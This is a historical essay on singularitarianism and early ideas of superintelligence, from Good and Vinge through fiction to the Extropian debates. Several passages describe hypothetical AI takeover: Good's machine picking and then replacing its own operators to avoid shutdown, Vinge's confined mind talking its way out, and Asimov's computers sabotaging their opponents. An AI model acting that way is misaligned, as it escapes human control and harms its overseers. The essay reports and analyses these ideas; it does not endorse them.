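# Singularitarian advocacy and its place in the history of thinking about superintelligence

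## What "singularity" and "singularitarian" mean

Singularitarianism is the view that people should deliberately create intelligence greater than their own, and the name of a small movement that set out to do so. The movement developed on transhumanist mailing lists in the 1990s, among people who hoped to use technology to overcome ageing and other biological limits. In 2000 its best-known figure, the American AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founded a nonprofit, the Singularity Institute, to build a beneficial superintelligence. Within a few years he was mostly warning about the dangers of building one badly. Both the hope and the warning drew on earlier ideas, and people who argue about "the singularity" often have different ones in mind.

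The simplest of these ideas is superintelligence, a mind that far surpasses the best human minds in practically every intellectual task, so a program that beats every chess grandmaster but can do nothing else does not qualify. The definition does not specify what the mind is made of, whether it has feelings, or what it wants.

### Good's intelligence explosion

I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, described a route to such a mind in a lecture at IBM in December 1958. The printed version, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959), is mostly about neurons and early artificial neural networks, but on its last page Good imagined a machine, costing perhaps $100 million, that was good enough to design a better one. He wrote that an "explosion" would clearly occur at that point. Machines would take over all the problems of science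 and technology, and people would no longer need to work. He thought the result would be utopia or human extermination, depending on how the machines handled the matter, so the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings.

Good also expected little warning, because he thought a mechanical brain would probably be of no real use until it neared a critical size. There would then be only a short gap between having no very good machine and having a great many. He favoured simulating intelligence on ordinary computers because that work would lengthen the transition and give people a chance to adapt.

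Good described the steps in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962). He suggested that the main difficulty was building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with a baby's potential would cost many times more, but one with the infant Newton's potential would cost only a small percentage more than that. People could then educate the machine, teach it how it worked, and ask it to design a larger and more economical successor. By "explosive" Good meant "far faster than has ever occurred before in any science". He guessed that the date would be 1978. He admitted that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, though he thought the odds were against it.

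Later writers quote the version in Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one able to "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Its successors could do the same, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this process the intelligence explosion.

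The argument is short and depends heavily on its definition. If a machine outdoes every engineer at everything, it also outdoes them at building machines. The harder questions are whether people can build the first such machine, and whether each redesign improves the machine enough to make the next one possible. On the first question, Good was answering the computing pioneer B. V. Bowden, who had remarked on television that nobody needed a machine with human intelligence because the usual method of making human brains was easier. Good replied that if engineers could build such a machine at all, they could probably reach ultraintelligence for double the cost, though he offered no evidence for that figure.

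Good opened his 1965 paper by saying that human survival depended on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine. A few pages later he called it "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He put its value at a million times that of the economist John Maynard Keynes, but added that "the sign is uncertain", meaning the value might be hugely negative. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build the machine in the twentieth century, but nobody did.

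In *Some future social repercussions of computers* (1970), Good proposed an association for dealing with the dangers of an ultraintelligent machine. He hoped that people would have thoroughly discussed the implications and safeguards by 1980. He also rejected the idea that operators could just cut the power. The machine could recommend its own operators, see that they were well paid, choose older men with no fear for their jobs, and eventually replace them with robots. People would have to watch the machine's "motivation", as they do with politicians. Good had thus argued both for building the machine early and for worrying about its goals, thirty years before anyone founded an institute to pursue either aim. Luke Muehlhauser, then the Singularity Institute's executive director, reprinted the relevant passages from the 1970 paper in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012), a timeline of early arguments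 about AI catastrophe.

### Vinge's singularity

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and a science-fiction novelist, supplied the term "singularity". The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction traces this use of the word to his 1983 article in the magazine *Omni*. In mathematics and physics, a singularity is a point where an equation stops giving usable answers, as at the centre of a black hole. Vinge thought forecasts of human history would fail in a similar way.

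Vernor Vinge presented *The Coming Technological Singularity* at a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993. He predicted that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He added that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. The thirty years ended in 2023, but 2030 has not yet passed.

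Vinge listed four routes:

- engineers might build computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent;
- large computer networks, together with their users, might "wake up" as a single superhuman entity;
- links between people and computers might become so close that the users count as superhumanly intelligent;
- biologists might find ways to improve the human brain itself.

Only the first route is artificial intelligence in the ordinary sense. Vinge suspected that strengthening human minds with machines, which he called intelligence amplification, would be the easier route, because evolution has already solved the hardest problems in building a person. He based his date on the pace of hardware improvement, which had been remarkably steady for decades, since the first three routes depend largely on better hardware.

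Vinge compared what would happen next to the arrival of human beings among the animals. Natural selection solves problems by trying things out in the world, while people run "what if" simulations in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that could run such simulations faster still would leave people behind in the same way, and could make yet more intelligent minds on a shorter timescale. Vinge called this the point where "our old models must be discarded and a new reality rules". Stanislaw Ulam recalled that his colleague, the mathematician John von Neumann, had spoken in the 1950s of technology approaching "some essential singularity". Vinge took him to mean ordinary progress growing very fast, whereas Vinge himself considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity.

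Vinge listed human extinction among the singularity's possible results, and he did not promote it. He complained that Good had described the runaway process but not its most disturbing consequence, that such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. He doubted that anyone could confine a superhuman mind, because one that thought a million times faster than its jailers would eventually talk its way out. He also doubted that built-in rules would help, since rules strict enough to work would weaken the machine and competition would favour its unrestricted rivals. He thought a ban would fail because any country that forbade the technology would merely ensure that someone else got it first. People could still choose the starting conditions, he thought, which he compared to nudging an avalanche.

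Vinge also described how he might be wrong. If nobody could automate the design work needed for further hardware progress, performance would level off in the early 2000s. The world would have very powerful computers, but they would never "wake up", and the period would probably look like a golden age.

### Three ideas that share a word

"Singularity" had acquired so many uses that Yudkowsky tried to sort them in *Three Major Singularity Schools* (2007). He gave each school a modest core claim and a much bolder strong claim.

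| School | Core claim | Strong claim | Advocates he named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much will change | Progress follows smooth, typically exponential curves, so forecasters can date new inventions fairly precisely | The inventor Ray Kurzweil, John Smart and, with a question mark, Alvin Toffler |
| Event horizon | Minds smarter than ours will make the future different in kind, far stranger than new gadgets could | Nobody can predict anything that happens after such minds exist | Vinge |
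| Intelligence explosion | Smarter minds can make minds that are smarter still | Each improvement sets off more than one further improvement, and machines climb rapidly to superintelligence | Good and Yudkowsky himself |

The core claims are compatible, but the strong versions contradict one another. Suppose a forecaster extends Moore's law, the long-running trend towards denser computer chips, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI and predicts the state of the world in 2099. The event-horizon school must object that nobody can make such a forecast. An explosion theorist will object that the old curve no longer applies, because the researchers are now machines that think at the speed of transistors. Those two also disagree with each other, since the claim that machines will improve quickly until they reach physical limits is itself a prediction about what happens beyond the horizon.

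The event horizon claim looks the weakest of the strong claims. The standard argument for it is that you could only predict the moves of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, if you played as well as it did. That is true of the moves, but a poor player could still have predicted who would win. Similarly, not knowing what methods a superior mind will use need not prevent us from predicting some things about the outcome.

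Yudkowsky had a side in this dispute, and the people he categorized don't all fit neatly into his categories. He listed Vinge only under the event horizon, but in 1993 Vinge based his date on a hardware curve and described an intellectual runaway much like Good's. Usage has also changed. Yudkowsky held that the word originally meant Vinge's unpredictable future, while the philosopher David Chalmers reported in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* that it now often means the intelligence explosion. The confusion has lasted. When Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said in July 2026 that "we are now in the singularity", he described one exponential curve with no decisive tipping point. That is a claim about accelerating change, and it could be true without an explosion in Good's sense.

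### Why the strength of the feedback matters

A small calculation shows how much steady acceleration can differ from an explosion. Let $x$ be the level of some technology, starting at 1, and $t$ the time in years.

In the first case, growth is proportional to the current level at a rate of 0.1 a year, so $dx/dt = 0.1x$ and $x = e^{0.1t}$. The percentage growth rate stays constant, as if the same human engineers kept improving the product at the same pace, and $x$ doubles about every 6.9 years.

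In the second case growth is proportional to the square of the level: $dx/dt = 0.1x^2$, which gives $x = 1/(1 - 0.1t)$. The percentage growth rate now rises with the level, as it might if a product helped engineer its own improvements. The first doubling takes five years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into ten years.

| Year | Growth proportional to level | Growth proportional to its square |
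|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 2 |
| 9 | 2.5 | 10 |
| 9.9 | 2.7 | 100 |
| 10 | 2.7 | infinite |

An observer would struggle to tell the two apart for the first few years. Yudkowsky compares the process to a nuclear chain reaction, which has a similar threshold. If each improvement leads on average to 0.9 more, the chain dies out after about ten improvements in all, but at 1.1 it keeps growing.

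Neither equation is evidence about real AI. Intelligence, $x$, has no agreed unit, and whoever writes the equation chooses the exponent. An equally simple equation, with growth proportional to the square root of the level, gives only 2.25 after ten years. The infinity is also a sign that the model has broken down, because real machines run into limits of energy, materials and time long before year ten.

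Whether an intelligence explosion would happen depends on the real return on reinvested intelligence, which Yudkowsky himself later treated as an open problem in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. More recently, Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* divided the feedback loop into three, in which AI improves software, chip designs, or chip production. The software loop has the shortest delays and will probably be automated first. The production loop has the longest delays because it requires building factories. So even if the software loop alone didn't cause an explosion, one could still happen once the slower loops were also running.

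### Who counts as a singularitarian

The meaning of "singularitarian" has shifted about as much as that of "singularity". Mark Plus, a member of the Extropian circle, coined the word in 1991 for a person who believed in the concept of a singularity. Yudkowsky recalled, in a passage quoted in an Alignment Forum entry on the term, that he asked Plus for "ownership of the word", received it, and defined it "to involve activism". In *The Singularitarian Principles* (2000), he required a singularitarian both to think it desirable to create greater-than-human intelligence by technology and to work towards it.

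Kurzweil loosened the word again in his 2005 bestseller *The Singularity Is Near*. He defined a singularitarian as someone who understands the singularity and "has reflected on its implications for his or her own life", which doesn't require any activism. Other writers have gone further and applied the label to anyone who predicts a singularity, according to LessWrong's *Singularitarianism* (2013). The entry also records Yudkowsky's suggestion, perhaps a joke, that the original activists call themselves "Elder Singularitarians".

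Singularitarians are easily confused with transhumanists and Extropians. A transhumanist thinks people should use technology to overcome biological limits, and may care about longer life while having no opinion on superintelligence. The Extropians were the libertarian, optimistic branch of transhumanism that formed around the Extropy Institute from about 1990. Max More, their leading thinker, circulated a lexicon in 2001 that lists their values, including "Boundless Expansion", "Dynamic Optimism" and "Spontaneous Order". None of these requires a superintelligence, though many Extropians expected one. Singularitarians mostly came out of this community and wrote for it. The *Singularitarian FAQ*, edited by Gordon Worley, assumed that readers already knew transhumanist ideas and directed newcomers to read the Transhumanist FAQ first.

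Who belongs in this history depends on how "singularitarian" is defined. Asterisk's *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, a magazine essay about the belief systems of Silicon Valley, defines singularitarianism as the belief that humans will create a superhuman intelligence in the medium-term future. That definition includes a campaigner who wants to outlaw superintelligence because she expects it soon, although by Yudkowsky's definition she is close to the opposite of a singularitarian. Yudkowsky's definition also excludes Vinge, who expected the singularity and dreaded much of it. Good comes closer to meeting it, since he thought human survival depended on building a superintelligent machine and spent much of his 1965 paper on how to design one.

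## Machine revolt in fiction and in warnings, 1863 to 2005

Stories about machines displacing their makers are much older than any plan to build a superintelligence. Their writers had very different aims. Samuel Butler was writing satire, Karel Čapek was attacking industrial society, and Isaac Asimov wanted to reassure people about robots. Of the scientists who took up the subject after 1950, some warned of machine rule and one welcomed being replaced. Two of the most quoted, Norbert Wiener and Marvin Minsky, were worried about something other than a revolt.

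### Butler's joke about evolution

In June 1863 *The Press*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, published *Darwin among the Machines*, a letter signed "Cellarius". The writer was Samuel Butler, an Englishman farming sheep in the colony, who had been reading Charles Darwin. Butler described machines as a new kingdom of life, descended from the lever, that evolves through its usefulness to people as animals evolve through natural selection. He compared watches, which are smaller than the clocks they developed from, to living vertebrates that are smaller than their extinct relatives, and suggested that clocks might one day die out "like the earlier saurians".

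Butler then asked what creature would succeed humanity as ruler of the earth. He answered that people were building it themselves, by giving machines a "self-regulating, self-acting power" that would do for them what intellect does for people. The machines would be free of greed, jealousy and regret. People would live under them as horses and dogs live under people, and would probably be better off than in their "present wild state", because the machines would need people to feed, repair and reproduce them. In this account people lose their position gradually and without a revolt, as more of them spend their lives tending machines.

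Near the end of the letter Butler abruptly called for "war to the death". He wanted every machine destroyed, a far broader demand than the computer scientist Bill Joy's proposal in 2000 to give up certain dangerous technologies. Butler argued that any objection that this was impossible only proved that human servitude had already begun.

This is hard to read as a policy. The letter jokes about courtship between steam engines, and Butler supports his prediction that machines will treat people kindly by claiming that meat-eating has made farm animals happier. But he makes a good point about servitude, because people can come to depend on a technology so heavily that they cannot give it up, even long before the technology is intelligent.

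Butler expanded the letter twice, and it became the machine chapters of his satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872). The narrator visits a country that destroyed most of its machines centuries earlier, after a professor convinced people that machines would supplant the human race. They spared anything that had been in use for more than 271 years, a figure reached by haggling, and then fought a civil war over the decision. The professor argues more carefully than Cellarius did. He says that he fears none of the existing machines, only the speed at which they are changing. A mollusc has little consciousness, he argues, so we can infer little about later machines from the dullness of present ones. He also rejects the objection that machines cannot reproduce, since red clover cannot reproduce without the bumblebee and nobody concludes that clover has no reproductive system.

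Butler also included a spokesman for the other side, who argues that machines are limbs kept outside the body. On this view, a spade lengthens the forearm, a human being is a "machinate mammal" who evolves by adding tools to himself, and there is no rival race to fear. The Erewhonians preferred the professor's argument. In the prefaces to *Erewhon*, Butler recalled that a second newspaper article had treated machines "from a different point of view", and that this view eventually led him to the biological theory of *Life and Habit*.

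Reviewers assumed that the machine chapters made fun of Darwin. Butler denied it, professed "the most profound admiration" for him, and said his target was the "specious misuse of analogy" in another book, which he would not name. He told Darwin privately that he meant *The Analogy of Religion*, an eighteenth-century defence of Christianity by Bishop Joseph Butler. So the best-known early argument for machine takeover was partly an exercise in making an absurd conclusion sound plausible. That does not refute the argument, and later readers have often taken it at face value. The chapters also reached the circles from which the singularitarians came when Joseph Fineman posted them to the Extropians' mailing list in August 1999 as *The Book of the Machines (Butler)*.

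### Čapek's play about work

The robot uprising comes from a Czech play, Čapek's *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*, which opened in Prague in January 1921 and appeared in English in 1923. John Jordan explains in *The Czech Play That Gave Us the Word 'Robot'* that Čapek's brother Josef coined the word "robot" from *robota*, the forced labour of serfs. The robots are made of artificial flesh. Young Rossum, an engineer, designed them by leaving out whatever a worker does not need, such as happiness or the wish to play the piano.

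Most of the plot concerns economics. A robot costs $150, does the work of two and a half men, and runs for three-quarters of a cent an hour, including food. Any factory that does not buy robots will go out of business. Alquist, the company's builder, points out that every worker in the world will be unemployed. Harry Domin, the general manager, agrees, but says that within ten years goods will be practically free, poverty will be over, and people will live only to perfect themselves.

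Over the next ten years, American workers smash the robots that replaced them, so people give the robots guns to use against the workers. Governments then buy robots as soldiers and use them to fight wars. Women stop bearing children. The universities petition for limits on production, but the shareholders refuse, and the governments want larger armies. When the robots organise, they issue a manifesto ordering all robots to kill every human being, save the factories and mines, and go back to work.

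The besieged managers argue about the cause. Dr Gall, the head of research, confesses that he secretly made a few hundred robots more human. Domin's wife Helena had asked him to, hoping that more human robots would not hate people. Domin answers that "nobody can hate man more than man". Busman, who runs the business side, works out that only one robot in a million is of the new type and blames the number of robots, which customer demand determined. Alquist blames everyone present, including himself, for pursuing profit and progress. Busman tries to buy the robots off and dies on the railing that the managers have electrified. The robots kill the others except Alquist, whom they spare because he works with his hands. Their leader, Radius, later explains the massacre to him by saying that "slaughter and domination are necessary if you would be human beings."

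Londoners debated the play's meaning in June 1923, and The Spectator (1923) reported that the writer G. K. Chesterton assumed it referred to industry and capitalism. Čapek replied to the critics that he was "much more interested in men than in Robots", as quoted in the web essay *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*. The novelist Ivan Klíma, in *Čapek's Modern Apocalypse*, thinks the central conflict is between Domin, who wants to remake the world all at once, and Alquist, who would rather lay one brick than make grandiose plans. Klíma puts Čapek firmly on Alquist's side.

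Domin is the character who most resembles the singularitarians. I. J. Good would later imagine machines that ended the need for human work, and the singularitarians would hope for much the same. Domin hates poverty and drudgery, despises the shareholders' dividends, and wants to turn humanity into an aristocracy that is "maybe more than man". He still regrets nothing on what he calls the last day of civilization. Čapek gave him good motives, but the play criticizes the plan they produced.

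Čapek did not think machines could rebel. In 1935, after reading about a Moscow film in which mechanical robots trample the world, he protested in a newspaper column, published in English in 1996 as *The Author of the Robots Defends Himself*. He wrote that his own robots were products of chemistry, and that only a different kind of living matter could have become "a vehicle of life". He rejected "with outright horror" the thought that love or rebellion could awaken in cogwheels, and called it either an overvaluation of mechanics or an insult to life. He conceded that he had lost and that the public preferred the metal version.

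### Asimov's safeguards

Asimov, an American biochemist and science-fiction writer, grew up reading stories about metal robots that revolt and found them dull. In his introduction to *The Rest of the Robots* (1964), he complained that under the influence of Frankenstein and Rossum the magazines had endlessly printed the same plot, in which robots were created and destroyed their creator. He did not admire Čapek's play either, as Robohub's *Robot centenary* notes. He objected on engineering grounds that people put hilts on knives and insulation on wires, so they would presumably build safeguards into robots as well.

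Asimov's safeguards were the Three Laws of Robotics, which he first spelled out in the story "Runaround" (1942). A robot may not injure a human being, or allow one to come to harm by doing nothing. It must obey human orders unless they conflict with the first law. It must protect itself unless that conflicts with the first two. Asimov's characters call the public's dread of robots a "Frankenstein complex", and he plainly thought it irrational. The psychologist Iris Berent made a related case in the Los Angeles Times article *The real reason we're afraid of robots*, tracing the revolt plot to the way human minds separate thought from matter.

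In Asimov's stories the laws reliably prevent revolt, and the plots come from other things that go wrong. In "Runaround" two engineers on Mercury casually order a robot called Speedy to fetch selenium from a pool. Speedy is expensive, so the manufacturer has strengthened his third law, which makes him protect himself. The pool turns out to be dangerous, and as Speedy approaches, the drive to protect himself grows until it balances the weakly worded order. He circles the pool at that distance, babbling, while the men run out of time. One of them finally walks into danger so that the first law overrides the other two. Speedy has followed the laws throughout, but the engineers failed to foresee how they would combine.

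Even Asimov's reassuring robot stories include one, "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), in which people lose control of their future as thoroughly as in *R.U.R.*, although without bloodshed. Great computers manage the world economy and apply the first law to humanity as a whole. They have concluded that people would come to harm without them, so they quietly ruin the careers of those who oppose them. Susan Calvin, the robot psychologist who is Asimov's heroine, approves.

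Jack Williamson had already written a grimmer version in "With Folded Hands" (1947). His robots exist "to serve and obey, and guard men from harm", and they do this so thoroughly that they forbid any activity with risk and operate on the brains of people who resist. In 1974 the philosopher Laszlo Versenyi explained that a robot can follow a law against harming people only if it knows what is good and bad for them in every situation and in the long run, which would take almost infinite knowledge.

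Popular culture mostly went back to the plot Asimov disliked. The 2004 film *I, Robot* took its title from his 1950 collection. But as the Linda Hall Library, a science library in Kansas City, points out, the film includes the idea that mistreated robots might resent and rebel against their oppressors, an idea absent from the book.

### Turing, Wiener and Minsky on machines that do as they are told

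Alan Turing expected machines to take over and was calm about it. In a 1951 lecture in Manchester, "Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory", he considered what would follow if thinking machines were possible. They would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to one another, so they would probably soon "outstrip our feeble powers". He said people should expect the machines to take control at some stage, as Butler describes in *Erewhon*, but he did not say how this would happen or that the machines would be hostile. He told BBC listeners that year that even if people could keep the machines subservient, perhaps by switching off the power at strategic moments, the species should feel greatly humbled. He thought that if the danger came at all, it would almost certainly come within the next thousand years.

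In May 1960, *Science* published "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation" by Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines). The paper disputed the common belief that a machine can never escape its maker's control because it does only what its maker has programmed. Wiener's counter-example was a draughts program that had learned to beat its author, Arthur Samuel of IBM. A programmer may understand every rule by which such a machine learns and still be unable to foresee what it will do. Machines also act so fast that by the time their owners understand what is happening, it may be too late to stop it.

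Wiener wrote that if people cannot interfere with a machine once it is running, they "had better be quite sure" that its purpose is the one they really want. He imagined a bottle factory whose owner programs it for maximum productivity. The owner may go bankrupt with a stock of unsaleable bottles before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier. A more alarming example was a machine that learns to fight a nuclear war by playing war games. If the games' scoring rules differ from what the country wants, the machine may win on points even though the country does not survive.

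Samuel replied in the same journal that September. "A machine is not a genie, it does not work by magic", he wrote, arguing that it has no will of its own and that any intentions it appears to have are those its programmer specified. This is a fair answer to somebody who fears a rebellion, but it does not address Wiener's example, in which a bottle factory with no will bankrupts its owner by carrying out his instruction. Greater obedience might help with a machine that disobeys, but it would not have saved the manufacturer, who needed to ask for something else or keep the ability to stop the factory.

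One passage in Wiener's article sounds closer to the revolt plot. He compared machines to slaves, whom a master wants to be both clever and submissive, and observed that "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". But he was describing a conflict between the master's two wishes, and he did not predict an uprising.

Minsky, a co-founder of the artificial intelligence laboratory at MIT, made a similar point in his 1984 afterword to Vernor Vinge's novella *True Names*. He wrote that anyone who lets a servant choose the means risks having the servant misread the goal, as in the stories of Faust, the Sorcerer's Apprentice and the Monkey's Paw. Minsky gave more weight than Wiener had to a further difficulty, that human goals are themselves ambiguous. He thought people deceive themselves when they assume they know what they want and merely have trouble expressing it. He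 suggested that a sensible person with three wishes from a genie might use the first to ask, "Tell me, please, what is it that I want the most!"

Minsky thought the risk was greatest with programs that people design to make themselves ever more powerful. People would be tempted to build them, partly to gain power and partly to avoid the effort of working out their own desires. He warned that "the slightest accident of careless design" could lead such programs to put their goals ahead of ours. This is closer to the revolt plot than the bottle factory is, and one of his examples, a character in Vinge's novella, does develop new ambitions of its own. But Minsky blamed the designer's carelessness and did not suppose that the machines would resent being servants, as Radius does.

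### Moravec, Warwick and de Garis on being replaced

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, agreed that intelligent machines threatened human existence but wanted to build them anyway. In *Mind Children* (1988) he predicted that robots with human intelligence would be common within fifty years. He thought that machines only as clever as people would have enormous advantages in any competition with people and would eventually displace them. He called these machines our children and expected people to take pride in them as descendants.

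He wanted to hurry because he thought the universe was dangerous. Sooner or later, he argued, an unstoppable virus will evolve, an asteroid will hit the earth, or the sun will expand. A bigger and more capable culture can detect and survive more of these events, and one that grows fast enough has some chance of lasting forever. He concluded that "we have very little choice" if our culture is to remain viable.

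Moravec's argument depends on what has to survive. If it is human culture, machines that carry on human knowledge can preserve it, and the end of biological humanity is like one generation replacing another. But if the people now living and their biological descendants have to survive, his proposal risks extinction much sooner in order to avoid it in the distant future. He also suggested that individuals could join the machines by having a robot surgeon copy their brains into a computer piece by piece. People disagree about whether the copy would be the same person, and those who think it would be someone else have little reason to want the procedure.

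Kevin Warwick, professor of cybernetics at the University of Reading, agreed with most of Moravec's forecast but hated the prospect. Early in *March of the Machines* (1997), he described a world in 2050 where machines rule and keep humans as labourers. He argued that humans dominate the earth because they are its most intelligent creatures, that machines may become more intelligent than humans in the fairly near future, and that machines will then dominate the earth.

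The third step follows from the first two only if the machines would try to dominate or would end up dominating without trying. Warwick supported it by pointing out that people hunt, cage and eat less intelligent animals. Butler had used the same comparison in 1863 to comfort his readers, arguing that people are kind to their horses and dogs. Because the analogy supports both conclusions equally well, it is weak evidence for either. Warwick himself tried to keep up with the machines. He had surgeons implant a transponder in his arm in 1998 and electrodes in a nerve in 2002, and he later argued that people should merge with machines.

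In *The Artilect War* (2005), Hugo de Garis predicted a war between humans over whether to build "artilects" (artificial intellects), machines with godlike intelligence. De Garis, an Australian-born researcher, had spent years trying to build "artificial brains" by evolving neural networks in electronic hardware. He expected the question to divide humanity late in the twenty-first century. Cosmists would consider building artilects the highest purpose a species could have, while Terrans would consider even a small chance of extermination unacceptable.

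He reasoned that the Terrans would have to strike before the first artilect existed, since afterwards they might lose any contest. The Cosmists would see this coming and arm themselves. He expected billions of deaths, because the war would be fought with late twenty-first-century weapons and the survival of the species would be at stake. Much of this extrapolates from the growing death tolls of past wars, and it barely considers treaties or the many people who would take neither side.

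De Garis admitted he was torn, but he sided with the Cosmists and continued to work on artificial brains. He therefore counts as a singularitarian by Yudkowsky's 2000 definition, which does not require expecting a good outcome.

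## The Extropians and the first advocates of a singularity, 1988 to 1998

Moravec and de Garis each argued independently for superhuman machines, but organised advocacy began in Los Angeles, around the magazine *Extropy* and the mailing list that grew out of it. Its readers cared as much about cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them), digital money and private law as about artificial intelligence, and many of them doubted that a singularity was coming. But Yudkowsky and the Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom both worked out their early views of superintelligence in arguments with them.

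### Two graduate students and a magazine

Max O'Connor grew up in Britain in the 1970s. He told *The Observer* (1995) that people there found him too weird to talk to about his interests. While studying at Oxford, he became the first person in Europe to sign up with the American cryonics firm Alcor. He then moved to Los Angeles for a doctorate in philosophy and there met Tom Bell, another graduate student, who wrote as T. O. Morrow. They chose the word "extropy", the opposite of entropy, to stand for longer life, expansion into space, human control over nature, and order that emerges without a planner. O'Connor renamed himself Max More as a constant reminder to keep improving, according to *The Politics of Transhumanism*.

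The first issue of the magazine *Extropy* came out in the late summer of 1988, in a print run of 50 copies. According to *The Extropian Creed*, the magazine led to an email list in 1991, a conference in 1994 and a website in 1996, which replaced the paper edition in 1997. More announced the launch of the Extropy Institute in the ninth of the magazine's seventeen issues. The magazine's contents, as listed in Reboil's *Extropy*, include a long series on neural networks, a plan for colonising the oceans, and articles on melatonin, wormholes and monogamy.

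### Optimism and the free market

More kept revising a statement of what Extropians believed. The version he posted to the list in July 1996, *The Extropian Principles*, had five headings. "Boundless Expansion" meant more intelligence, an unlimited lifespan and the settlement of space. "Self-Transformation" and "Intelligent Technology" covered the means, from meditation to brain implants. "Dynamic Optimism" meant expecting a good future and working to bring it about. More distinguished this from faith, which he thought made people wait passively for God, the state or extraterrestrials to rescue them.

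The fifth principle, "Spontaneous Order", was the political one. More argued that market prices carry more information than any group of experts could gather, so experts cannot run a complex society well from the centre. He hoped people would move beyond democracy to a system of dispersed power coordinated by trade. He promised Extropians would "vigorously resist" any state that imposed its own judgment of which self-experiments were safe.

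That position is much easier to defend for a drug that someone tries on himself than for a technology whose failure would kill other people who never agreed to the experiment. More favoured "careful and cautious development of powerful technologies", but he did not explain who would restrain a careless developer.

This version of the principles mentions the singularity in only one sentence, where More describes it as a horizon that progress is approaching "in the eyes of some of us". An Extropian could therefore accept all five principles and still reject the idea of a singularity.

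### What the best-known members were arguing

Several members wanted to build spontaneous order in software. Hal Finney, a programmer, wrote in *Extropy* about protecting privacy with electronic cash. Nick Szabo, a computer scientist, proposed "smart contracts", agreements that software would carry out without a court. In 1998 Wei Dai, a computer engineer, published b-money, a scheme for making payments and enforcing contracts without a government. Finney later received the first Bitcoin payment. Max More said, in a comment published by Roots of Progress, that Finney and several other Extropians created Bitcoin, but the evidence doesn't establish this because Bitcoin's creator used a pseudonym.

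Robin Hanson had worked on artificial intelligence at Lockheed and NASA before he became an economist. In *Extropy* he proposed "idea futures", markets where people would bet on disputed questions and profit if they were right. He also wrote about uploads, human minds copied into computers. He expected that if uploads came before other forms of AI, cheap copying would greatly increase the supply of labour and push wages down towards the cost of running a copy.

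Bostrom joined the list in 1995, when he was a student. In a 1997 paper, "Predictions from Philosophy?", he proposed a new kind of philosophy that would try to predict the future. Yudkowsky was a teenager who had left formal education early, and he was much more certain than Bostrom about what was coming.

### "Staring into the Singularity"

Yudkowsky had read a sentence in a library copy of a book by Vinge about history reaching a point where "extrapolation breaks down". He thought Vinge was right and knew how he would spend the rest of his life. In November 1996, aged seventeen, he put an essay called "Staring into the Singularity" online. He told the list in *Sites* (1996) that he meant it to emphasize how incomprehensible a mind smarter than ours would be. The essay also offered an "Interim Meaning Of Life", which was "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!"

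In 1998, Yudkowsky explained what he meant by "interim". He did not know what was ultimately good, but he thought a superintelligence would be better than people at working it out, more likely to be motivated by the answer, and better able to act on it. He therefore thought that creating one was the best thing to do in the meantime, whatever the ultimate good turned out to be. A later version of the essay added the more urgent argument that roughly 150,000 people die every day and that a superintelligence could prevent these deaths.

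The first argument rests on three assumptions: that there are moral truths, that greater intelligence helps a mind find them, and that a mind that finds them will act on them. Yudkowsky saw the risk in the first assumption, writing that if morality depends on the observer, he "could be suicidally wrong". He gave the third much less scrutiny, although people often know what is right and do something else.

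In 1996 Yudkowsky had been sure that superintelligent beings would be ethical and would therefore keep him alive and upgrade him. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams* (September 1998), he thought he had got large parts of his 1996 essay wrong. He still expected such beings to be ethical, but now accepted that they might take people apart for spare atoms, perhaps just because it was efficient. He wrote that his commitment would hardly change whether the odds of the outcomes he was considering were 0% or 90%. He reasoned that humanity would die out eventually anyway, and might as well die giving birth to something greater. Moravec had also accepted that machines would replace humanity, but he valued them as heirs to human culture, while Yudkowsky cared most that they would know what was worth doing.

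### The 1998 debate

Hanson thought conversations about the singularity wandered too much for anyone to examine the idea properly. He therefore asked 34 people to criticise Vinge's version in particular, in comments of up to 1,500 words, as he explained in *Upcoming Vinge Singularity Discussion* (1998). Thirteen did, Vinge replied, and the list then held an open discussion for two weeks in September. Hanson edited the results as *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*.

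Much of the argument was about Vinge's comparison of people to goldfish, which have no hope of understanding human affairs. Finney replied that insects do well around people. A butterfly does not know what a person is, but it avoids large animals, which helps it because some people chase butterflies. Lice and cockroaches have done even better. Finney concluded that people might correctly predict some simple things about minds far beyond their own. Such predictions would offer only limited protection, because a butterfly that avoids people still cannot foresee a pesticide.

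Hanson argued more broadly that people can learn any concept that someone explains in enough detail, because they have language and can think abstractly, whereas goldfish fail to understand us because they cannot think abstractly at all. Damien Sullivan, another member of the list, compared people and superintelligences to an old computer and a new one, which can both run the same programs if they have enough time and memory. He saw no reason to believe that a superintelligence would differ from us in kind, as a computer differs from a wristwatch. But he conceded that some ideas might have too many parts for a human memory to hold, which in practice could leave people nearly as lost as Vinge feared.

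Bostrom worried that people who believed nothing could be known about the world after a singularity would see no reason to try to make it go well. He thought much was predictable, because a superintelligence would have the values its makers gave it and the power to reshape the world to suit those values. One could therefore roughly forecast the outcome by asking who would build the machine and what they wanted.

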